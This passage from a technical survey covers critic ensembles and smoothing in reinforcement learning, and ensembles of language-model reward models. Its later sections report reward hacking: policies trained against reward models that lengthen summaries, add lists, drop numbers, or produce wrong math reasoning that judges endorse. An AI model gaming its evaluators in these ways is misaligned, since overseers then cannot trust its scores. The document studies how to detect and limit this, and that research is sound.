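Shifts that score well get more weight, so the average points towards them. For a critic Q̂ = 0.5a, the noise w averages to 0 and w² averages to 1, so the expected slope is exactly 0.5. On the rippled critic with σ = 0.2, it is also 0.5 to many decimal places.

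Na and Lee show that this is the ordinary policy gradient for a policy that adds normal noise to each action. The actor therefore climbs the return of a noisy policy, which can give it a direction where the original return gives none. In their toy task, if the rewarded interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the smoothed slope is about 0.11 at a = 0 but about 0.00002 at a = −0.5, which is too small to be useful. In their plots, the critic trained this way showed the rewarded region more clearly than DDPG's critic, which was irregular.

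Adding a constant to every score leaves the derivative unchanged but makes this estimator noisier, because the estimator multiplies the constant by w/σ. A constant of 100 adds noise with a standard deviation of 500 to each sample, or about 71 after averaging the 50 samples that Na and Lee used per state. Saglam and Kalogerias avoid this by subtracting the score of the unshifted action. Na and Lee's algorithm also clips the shifted actions to the allowed range. At the edge of the range no shift can point outwards, so a positive constant added to the scores pulls the actor inwards whatever the true slope.

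Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated robots, using both the original rewards and versions that change in steps. For example, HalfCheetah's stepped reward rises only when its speed crosses 0, 1, 3 or 5. The table gives average returns over five random seeds.

| Task | DDPG, stepped reward | Soft DDPG, stepped reward | DDPG, original reward | Soft DDPG, original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
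| Ant | 191 | 272 | 1,704 | 3,742 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,599 | 1,698 | 4,276 | 189 |
| Hopper | 15 | 22 | 1,244 | 884 |
| Walker2d | 13 | 80 | 2,218 | 1,650 |
| Humanoid | 580 | 144 | 2,496 | 438 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10,275 | 10,383 | 893 | 858 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 14,679 | 19,284 | 280 | 9,343 |

Soft DDPG had the higher average on six of the seven tasks with stepped rewards, but on only two with the original rewards. Some of its leads were small. On Hopper, it led by 7 points, and the stepped reward gave 5 points for each half-unit of forward movement, so the lead amounts to one or two half-units. Its lead on HalfCheetah was well within the variation between seeds.

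Na and Lee attribute the losses on the original rewards to the bias that smoothing introduces, though sampling noise may have caused some of them too. They prove that the bias can't exceed γLσ√m/(1 − γ), where m is the number of action components and L bounds how much the smoothed value can change per unit of action. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.2 and one component, the limit is about 20L. The proof assumes a reward without jumps, so it doesn't cover the tasks on which the method did best.

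Na and Lee tuned the noise scale σ on Ant, where performance collapsed at 0.001 and suffered at 0.5. They chose 0.2 and used it for every task, which may have favored Ant, one of the two robots on which Soft DDPG did best with the original reward. They did not compare Soft DDPG with TD3, so it is unclear how much smoothing the actor's objective helps beyond smoothing the target alone.

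## Penalising disagreement in large critic ensembles

TD3 uses the lower of two critics' scores in its training target. A minimum over more critics lowers the target further, which matters most in offline reinforcement learning. An, Moon and colleagues showed in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) that a minimum over enough critics can alone keep an actor from exploiting them. On one dataset, they needed 500 critics.

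### From a minimum to a penalty on disagreement

Suppose N critics score the same action, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ around a common mean m. The lowest score then averages

E[min] = m − cσ,

where c is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It equals 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. The minimum therefore acts like the mean score minus a multiple of the spread, and the number of critics sets the multiple. *UNIQ* (2026) gives its growth as roughly √(2 log N), which is slow. Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty.

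An algorithm can also choose the multiple k directly. Write Q̄ for the mean of the critics' scores and σ for their standard deviation. The actor then follows

∇(Q̄ − kσ) = ∇Q̄ − k∇σ.

The vector ∇σ points in the direction in which disagreement grows fastest, so subtracting it pushes the action back towards places where the critics agree. Writing zᵢ = (Q̂ᵢ − Q̄)/σ for the number of standard deviations by which critic i exceeds the mean, the whole gradient becomes a weighted average of the critics' own gradients:

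∇(Q̄ − kσ) = average over i of (1 − kzᵢ)∇Q̂ᵢ.

With k = 2, a critic one standard deviation below the mean gets a weight of 3, while one the same distance above gets −1, so the actor moves against that critic's gradient. The strict minimum puts all the weight on the lowest critic.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows what this can achieve. Replace its evaluator, J + 2a₂, with an ensemble in which critic i gives the score J + bᵢa₂, and let the false slopes bᵢ have mean 2 and standard deviation τ. The actor now climbs

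J + 2a₂ − kτ|a₂|.

Ascent ends at a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2 − kτ, or at a₂ = 0 if kτ is more than 2. The best possible J is 0.5.

| Penalty | Final J, τ = 1 | Final J, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| k = 0.56 (2 critics) | −0.53 | −1.39 |
| k = 1.54 (10 critics) | 0.39 | −1.20 |
| k = 2.25 (50 critics) | 0.50 | −1.08 |
| k = 3.04 (500 critics) | 0.50 | −0.94 |

When the critics disagree strongly about the false slope, the penalty changes where the ascent ends, which a smaller step size cannot do. But the actor still ends up far from the best action if the critics nearly agree on that slope, even when there are 500 of them.

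### What the spread responds to

The critics in the example disagree about a₂ because the data never vary in that direction. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial*, a survey of offline reinforcement learning theory, that coverage can be measured direction by direction. If the data lie close to a line, their covariance matrix has a small eigenvalue in the perpendicular direction, and the data barely constrain the fit in that direction.

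For critics that are linear in a list of features φ, theorists penalize an action in proportion to

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the dataset. Take 100 data points whose features have size 1 along one axis and 0.1 along the other, with no correlation between them. The diagonal entries of Λ are then 100 and 1, so a unit step costs 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, treat the spread of an ensemble as an estimate of this quantity.

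The formula depends only on where the data lie, not on the rewards, so it doesn't reflect errors that every critic makes for some other reason. If the recorded rewards are wrong, or if the network architecture extends every upward trend past the data, all the critics will be wrong together and their spread can stay small. The mean false slope of 2 in the table represents errors of this kind.

### SAC-N and the 500 critics

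An and colleagues extended SAC from 2 critics to N. Their algorithm, SAC-N, uses the lowest critic score in both the critics' target and the actor's objective. They tested it on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. Scores on D4RL run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert trained online. The "medium" datasets come from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

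With 10 critics on the medium HalfCheetah dataset, the gap between the mean and the minimum of their values was much larger for random actions than for actions from the dataset. This difference grew with the number of critics. Training pulls all the critics towards the same values for the dataset's actions, but nothing does so for other actions.

The medium Hopper dataset was much harder. SAC with two critics scored 0.8 there, and so did the 10-critic version that Yang and colleagues later ran. In An and colleagues' own experiments, 50 critics scored 7.3 and 500 scored 100.3, although the multiple c rises only from 2.25 to 3.04. This jump would fit the two-dimensional example, in which the penalty fails until it outweighs the false slope the critics share, but changing N also alters training in other ways.

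Five critics or fewer were enough for datasets that record a policy's whole training run, even on Hopper. Those datasets contain many different actions, which leaves less room for a false peak in the critics' value estimates.

### Why aligned gradients hide the danger

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to their action-gradients. Suppose all the critics agree at a dataset action a, and let gⱼ be the gradient of critic j there, scaled to length 1. After a short step of length t in direction w, critic j's score has changed by about t⟨w, gⱼ⟩. The variance of the scores is therefore

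t² wᵀVw,

where V is the variance matrix of the gradients. If the gradients nearly coincide, V is small and the critics keep agreeing as the action leaves the data.

If half the critics' gradients point 8 degrees to the left of some direction and half point 8 degrees to the right, a step of length t along the middle direction raises every score by 0.99t. The spread of the scores stays at zero, so taking the minimum over any number of critics imposes no penalty. The actor climbs in this direction because it is the direction of the average gradient.

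For the general case, An and colleagues proved a bound. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, some direction exists in which the variance is at most

(1/d) × ((N − 1)/N) × t²ε,

where d is the number of action components. With Hopper's three torques, 50 critics and ε = 0.01, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.06t. If the gradients pointed evenly in all directions, it would be 0.58t in every direction.

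Their remedy is EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), which adds a term to the critics' loss at dataset actions:

(Q̂ᵢ(s,a) − y)² + (η/(N − 1)) × sum over pairs i ≠ j of cos(∇ₐQ̂ᵢ, ∇ₐQ̂ⱼ).

The first term of the loss fits the target y as before. The second, a cosine term weighted by η, penalizes gradients that point the same way. The preferred objective was to maximize the smallest eigenvalue of V directly, but this takes too much computation. The cosine term instead maximizes the sum of the eigenvalues, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of critics.

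With two action components and four critics whose gradients are spaced at right angles, a step of length t in any direction lowers at least one critic's score by at least 0.71t. The minimum score therefore falls in every direction, so it has a local peak at the dataset action. The true return has only one gradient at each action, but EDAC's cosine term drives the critics' gradients apart even where the data determine the true gradient well, so it does not make any single critic's gradient more accurate. The loss itself creates some of the disagreement that the actor avoids.

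In practice, the actor does not simply copy the dataset. An and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded ones and found a wider range of distances for SAC-N and EDAC than for conservative Q-learning (CQL), the leading method at the time. CQL directly lowers the scores of actions the policy is likely to take and raises those of recorded actions.

### The D4RL results

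The table gives scores from 2021, averaged over four random seeds, with the number of critics in brackets. The CQL scores come from An and colleagues' own runs.

| Dataset | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| Hopper, medium | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Hopper, expert | 106.5 | 110.3 (500) | 110.1 (50) |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.5 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
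| Walker2d, expert | 109.3 | 107.4 (100) | 115.1 (10) |
| Robot hand with pen, human demonstrations | 35.2 | 9.5 (100) | 52.1 (20) |
| Average of 18 walking and running datasets | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

EDAC barely improved the average score but needed far fewer critics. The clearest evidence that gradient alignment was the problem comes from runs on Hopper, all with 50 critics. Raising η from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 7.3 to 102.2 on the medium dataset and from 2.3 to 110.3 on the expert one. An and colleagues also plotted returns against the similarity of the least similar pair of gradients as N grew, but this is weaker evidence because the least similar pair in a larger ensemble will be less similar by chance alone.

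Too much diversity hurt performance. On data from a random policy, the same change in η lowered Hopper's score from 25.3 to 9.3, so An and colleagues turned off the diversity term for that dataset. On a medium policy's replay data, η = 5 lowered the score from about 101 to 21.

Another experiment raised the spread of the scores directly. On expert Walker2d data, the strongest version had a standard deviation of 10.6 at recorded actions and 15.1 at random ones, and its return was 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236. The penalty needs a contrast in spread between recorded and unfamiliar actions, and raising the spread everywhere mostly adds pessimism about both.

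Small critics run well in parallel, so training time grew much less than the number of critics. A thousand training steps on Hopper took 21 seconds with 2 critics, 44 seconds with 500, and 31 seconds with EDAC. Memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes with 500 critics, but only to 1.8 with EDAC.

### Critics trained on a common target

SAC-N and EDAC compute one pessimistic target and train every critic on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, objected that this practice undermines the penalty. They compared two ways of training an ensemble to evaluate a fixed policy μ:

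shared target: y = r + γ(Q̄(s′,μ(s′)) − σ(s′,μ(s′)))

independent targets: yᵢ = r + γQ̂ᵢ(s′,μ(s′))

With independent targets, each critic learns only from its own estimates of later states, and the algorithm subtracts the spread once, when it updates the actor. If a recorded action leads to a state whose value the critics disagree about widely, they come to disagree about the action too. A shared target would teach them all the same value for the action, and their disagreement about the state would only lower that value.

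The deduction can even become a bonus. A critic generalizes from one action to another, and the link may be negative, so that lowering the fitted value at one action raises the prediction at the other. Suppose the spread is 1 at a first action and 3 at a second, and a penalty at the second carries over to the first with a factor of −0.5. The total penalty at the first action is then 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. With independent targets, each critic's deviations are combined before the standard deviation is taken, so the penalty can't be negative. In this example it is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, if the deviations at the two actions are independent.

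Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this difference for infinitely wide networks. They then ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics on small random datasets. In 221 runs that met the condition for convergence, the shared target gave a bonus to at least one action.

MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) uses independent targets, and its actor maximises the critics' mean value minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. Taking the minimum over the critics instead would require more than 10,000 of them to be as pessimistic as subtracting 4 standard deviations. On some tasks, MSG also adds a penalty like CQL's.

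The hardest test was antmaze, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. The dataset contains runs along arbitrary paths, so the algorithm has to combine pieces of different runs. On the two largest mazes, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics and 46.8 and 58.2 with four, while implicit Q-learning scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely at both ensemble sizes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

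The evidence from simpler robots is mixed. With four critics, a shared mean-minus-spread target did worse than a single critic, but a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did worse on 7 of 12 datasets, although An and colleagues had succeeded on similar datasets with a shared minimum over as many as 500 critics. The proof covers the mean minus the spread, not the minimum. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tuned the penalties for each task. Their results show that shared targets can fail badly, especially when values must propagate through many steps, but not that they always do.

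The practice has survived the objection. *GEM* (2026), for instance, trains all its critics on a common target and uses their minimum.

### Random pairs of critics for online learning

During online training, too large a penalty hinders learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, where they updated the critics 20 times per step of experience instead of once. More updates extract more from each experience, but they also make errors build up faster.

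REDQ keeps 10 critics and draws two at random for each update. It uses the lower of their two scores in the target for all 10 critics, and trains the actor to maximise the mean score of all 10.

When the target uses the minimum over a random subset of critics, its bias depends only on the subset's size, provided the critics' errors are independent and average zero. For a single action with normal errors and a subset of two, the bias is −0.56σ whether the ensemble has 10 critics or 100. With a full minimum, adding critics would make the bias more negative, but here it only reduces the noise in the critics' mean and in that mean's gradient. If the gradient errors of 10 critics were independent, averaging would cut their standard deviation to about a third. The critics share a target and a replay buffer, so the gain is probably smaller. The actor's update has no term that favours actions on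 which the critics agree.

On Ant, taking the minimum over all the critics in an ensemble of more than three made the scores so negative that training became unstable. Averaging 10 critics instead of taking a minimum worked better than SAC with 20 updates per step, but worse than REDQ. Across four simulated robots, REDQ averaged 1.4 times the return of a leading model-based algorithm halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end.

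Chen and colleagues also measured how much the bias varied between states and actions, and found that REDQ's bias varied much less than that of SAC or plain averaging. This measure is closer to gradient error than average bias is, although they did not compare gradients.

### Combining an ensemble with smoothing

Yang and colleagues tried to make 10 critics sufficient offline. Their algorithm, RORL (Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning), uses SAC-N's target. It also searches within a small radius of each recorded state for the change that alters a critic's score most, and trains the critic to reduce the difference. It can weight increases in the score more heavily than decreases, because overestimates do more harm. A similar term keeps the policy from changing abruptly between neighboring states.

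Smoothing alone could spread a high score from the data into places where no data support it. RORL therefore takes perturbed states, pairs them with the actor's own choice of action, and trains each critic towards

Q̂ᵢ − σ,

its current score minus the ensemble's standard deviation. This lowers the scores wherever the critics disagree near the data.

| Algorithm | Critics | Average over 15 D4RL datasets |
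|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 10 | 50.8 |
| EDAC | 10 | 71.2 |
| EDAC | 10–50 | 82.9 |
| RORL | 10 | 85.7 |

In these runs, EDAC with 10 critics scored 103.6 on the medium Hopper data. SAC-N had needed 500 critics, so diversifying the critics' gradients reduced the number required. On the expert Hopper data, however, EDAC averaged 77.0 with a standard deviation of 43.9 over four seeds.

Yang and colleagues removed RORL's terms one at a time and tested each version on the medium Walker2d data while an attacker disturbed the robot's observations. Performance fell most without the disagreement penalty and least without the critics' smoothing. The test does not show which term raised the scores when there was no attacker. RORL smooths the critic over states, not actions, so it limits the critic's gradient with respect to actions only indirectly.

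### Cheaper ensembles and misplaced agreement

Large ensembles of big networks still require a lot of computation, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing many critics for stable performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a design in which the critics share most of a network to save computation.

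Ghasemipour and colleagues had tested three earlier designs in which the critics share weights. Training 64 separate critics ran at 0.11 times the speed of training a single critic, while training one shared network with 64 outputs ran at 0.88 times. But on antmaze, all three shared designs failed for most settings, probably because critics that share weights make the same errors, though the experiments did not isolate the cause.

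Other recent work relies less on the number of critics. *UNIQ* fits critics at different expectiles (averages that weight errors above and below them differently) and uses its computation to calibrate the penalty. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains a diffusion model to detect unfamiliar actions. On two HalfCheetah datasets, its algorithm did about as well with two critics as with four. HalfCheetah is an easy test, since SAC-N needed only 10 critics there.

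Narrow datasets are a problem for all methods that rely on spread. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need its extra CQL-style penalty when the data came only from an expert, because the data contained no poor actions from which the critics could generalize. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same difficulty on Hopper data from experts and from a mixture of expert and medium policies. The critics became overconfident during training, and their spread was a poor guide to uncertainty outside the data. The paper also reports that diversifying the critics as EDAC does can help on these datasets, but requires more computation and lowers scores on others.

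## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Adding critics to an ensemble helps only against errors that differ from critic to critic. The same is true of reward models, and there researchers have measured how much of the error the members have in common. Write the score that member i gives to an output x as

rᵢ(x) = q(x) + c(x) + uᵢ(x),

where q is the true quality, c is the shared error and uᵢ is the member-specific error. If every reward model overrates bulleted lists by one point, that point belongs to c. If only one of them overrates exclamation marks, the excess belongs to that member's u.

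The usual ways of combining scores act only on the member-specific errors. Adding the same amount to every score raises the mean, the median and the minimum by that amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The combined score is therefore q + c plus some combination of the uᵢ, and its gradient includes all of ∇c.

### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the covariance of the members' errors to separate what averaging removes from what it leaves. Suppose N members score on a common scale, each member's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

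variance of the mean error = σ²(1/N + ρ(N − 1)/N).

If the errors of an ensemble's N members each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With independent errors it would be σ²/N, so the ensemble reduces variance as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent members would. With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. As N grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

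Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's reward to the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, under assumptions they call mild. If the members share a fixed error c, however, their average converges to q + c instead of the true value q. If c changes which answers score best, adding members can't close the gap between the policy's reward and the ideal.

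Disagreement can be measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N, which is exactly the part of σ² missing from the variance of the mean. For five members with σ = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If the members are equally accurate in each case, the ensemble that agrees most has the least reliable mean. (The formula assumes that no member has a constant offset of its own for a given prompt. Such an offset adds to the disagreement but doesn't change which answer has the highest mean score.)

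We can't determine the shared error c from the scores alone. If the true quality were q + h and the shared error were c − h, where h is any function that averages zero over the outputs, every member would give exactly the same scores. For example, if five reward models all score long answers one point higher, long answers may really be a point better, or all five models may overrate them. To tell which, we need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check.

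Outside evidence, such as a stronger judge's scores used in place of true quality, also contains errors. If the judge's errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², they raise the estimated variance of the ensemble's mean error by τ², just as if the members shared more error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors avoids this. In their simulation, where the true variance was 0.625 and τ² was 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one judge and 0.623 with two. If a judge shares the ensemble's errors, those errors cancel out of the comparison and the ensemble looks more accurate than it is.

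### Searching through more candidates

Suppose an algorithm draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let the errors of different answers be independent and normal, with σ = 1. If all the answers are equally good, the algorithm simply keeps the one with the largest mean error. To leading order, that error is

√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the mean error. With 1,000 candidates, a single evaluator overstates the quality of the chosen answer by 3.7. Five evaluators with ρ = 0.5 have v = 0.6 and overstate it by 2.9. They reach 3.7 only at 100,000 candidates. The KL distance from the original policy, which is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, grows meanwhile from 5.9 to 10.5. (The approximation runs high. The exact averages at 1,000 candidates are 3.2 and 2.5, and the five evaluators catch up at about 40,000.)

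So far the ensemble has only delayed the error. But if the answers differ in quality, a smaller error also leads to a better choice. Let true quality be normal with variance 1 and independent of the errors. The scores then have variance 1 + v, and on average a fraction 1/(1 + v) of the winner's lead over the average score is true quality. The chosen answer's quality, measured from the average answer, is therefore about

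√(2 ln K)/√(1 + v).

For 1,000 candidates this gives:

| Evaluator | v | Quality of the chosen answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Five independent members | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| No error | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |

Five correlated members raise the quality of the chosen answer by about 12 per cent, regardless of the number of candidates. An unlimited number of members would raise it by 15 per cent, and a perfect evaluator by 41 per cent. An ensemble with a large shared error therefore still delays the overstatement and improves the choice, but the shared error limits the improvement.

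In this model, quality never falls as the search widens. A decline requires another factor, such as heavy-tailed errors or a search that moves to places where the errors are larger. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant offset, the average overstatement is at most √(2v ln K), even if the candidates' errors depend on one another. The proof assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. It also covers a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, provided each new candidate's error still meets this condition given everything the search has found so far. Training a policy repeatedly can break the condition by moving the policy to outputs on which the evaluators are no longer calibrated.

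### Five reward models that differ in their fine-tuning

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward. Its choices between pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts became the training labels for much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random to match roughly how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

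The experimenters combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). They optimized each combination with best-of-N sampling, using up to 12,500 answers, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model's weights in small steps. Neither method differentiates the reward model, so the experiments test its scores but don't directly test its gradient.

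In best-of-N sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, an ensemble gave a gold reward up to about 30 per cent higher than a single model did, and up to about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined when the ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, but not when it used the minimum or penalised variance. The effect on individual answers was smaller, as the gold model scored the ensembles' answers above a single model's only about 58 per cent of the time with noisy labels.

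Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. On the noisy data, Coste and colleagues found that the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean, but only by about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. The policy was evidently exploiting errors specific to individual members, which a disagreement penalty can counter.

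Accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted which single reward models would fail. The model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-N sampling, while others with lower losses did.

### Different pretraining and the hacks that survived it

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, which is then fine-tuned on preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of these two stages. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries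 consistent with the source. The training labels for the first two tasks came from human preferences.

On held-out Reddit comparisons, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more about the outputs that one of them ranked highest. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds gave the pick 89 per cent of that gain, and models with different pretraining gave it 76 per cent. About 11 per cent of the apparent gain therefore came from errors tied to the fine-tuning seed, and about 13 per cent from errors tied to the pretraining seed. The remaining 76 per cent combines true quality with any error that all the models share, and their scores can't separate the two.

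Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed in either their pretraining seeds or their fine-tuning seeds, and used a larger T5 reward model as the gold reward. On the Reddit task, best-of-64 sampling with the mean score of the largest models beat the starting policy 90.0 per cent of the time with different pretraining seeds and 87.3 per cent with different fine-tuning seeds, compared with 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. The method of combining scores mattered less. With different pretraining seeds, taking the minimum score won 88.3 per cent of the time, and the other methods had win rates between those of the minimum and the mean.

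They also trained policies with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty, λ. The table gives the gold reward on the Reddit task, with ensembles that use the mean. A lower λ lets the policy move further from its starting point, so each row is a short overoptimization curve.

| Reward models | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
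| 220 million, five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million, five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, five fine-tuning seeds | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, five pretraining seeds | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion, single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion, five fine-tuning seeds | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion, five pretraining seeds | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

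Using different pretraining seeds for the ensemble members raised the peak gold reward and postponed its decline. With the smallest reward models, the gold reward still fell, but its peak was slightly higher and came at a looser penalty. With the middle size, only the ensemble with different pretraining seeds kept improving as far as λ = 0.01. With the largest reward models, the gold reward did not decline in this range, and the source of variation between members made little difference.

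These figures may overstate how well the ensembles work, because the gold model learned from the same preference data and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared answers using PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those preferences. When PaLM 2 was the judge, win rates fell more often as the KL distance grew.

They then found five specific changes in the outputs that ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent. In the assistant data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After PPO, about half the answers did, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. News summaries became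 shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

The growth in length fits the problem described earlier, in which all the critics extend an upward trend past the data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles are known to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data.

### Why the first experiment looks more favorable

Coste and colleagues' ensembles were no more diverse, since their members all started from the same pretrained model, which was the weaker kind of ensemble in the T5 experiments. The source of the labels is probably the more important difference. They used the same neural network to label the data and to score the results. If that network gives long answers scores that are too high, an overlong answer counts as an improvement. Their label noise was random, so it favored no particular kind of answer, whereas human preferences can contain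 consistent biases that every member learns.

The two studies also differed in how much they optimized the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each λ. Coste and colleagues mostly tracked the gold reward during a single run, when the policy may not yet have fully exploited the reward model. They did extend some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, with a small KL penalty, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable. Neither team varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

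Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of a biased judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with several language models as evaluators. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

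### How much error current evaluators share

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated language models' errors are when they judge which of two answers is better. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5 against 93.3 per cent), so more independent errors did not guarantee better decisions.

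*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Both studies used fixed items and right-or-wrong votes. Optimization could make these shared errors more common by steering a policy towards items that every judge gets wrong.

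Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three model families under a limited search, using a sixth model from another family to stand in for true quality. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. Compared with a single member, the panel reduced the overstatement after best-of-32 selection from 1.19 to 0.80 for one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The quality lost relative to the best available answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The normal model above also predicts that an ensemble corrects the score more than it improves the choice. But the experiment included only one panel of four, so the gain may depend on which models were in it.

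A second audit averaged results over every combination of the five reward models and used GSM8K so that a program could check the answers. Going from one member to five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other rules, including the minimum, a disagreement penalty, and weights based on the members' error covariance, clearly beat the plain mean. The mean of all five picked a correct answer on about 10 per cent of the test problems, although about 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of problems per attempt, so stronger models may give different results.

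Open-ended writing is harder to audit because no program can check it. Afrin and Shihab compared two separate reward models as stand-ins for true quality. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the estimated loss of quality was 4.0 with one model and 7.3 with the other. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed limit on the loss that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scale. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

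## Limiting how steep the evaluator can be

If every member of an ensemble overrates the same action, their disagreement doesn't reveal the error. A slope bound limits how far an evaluator can overrate an action even when there is no second evaluator to compare it with. With a bound of K, any two inputs x and y must satisfy

|f̂(x) − f̂(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. For a differentiable score, this means that the input-gradient is never longer than K.

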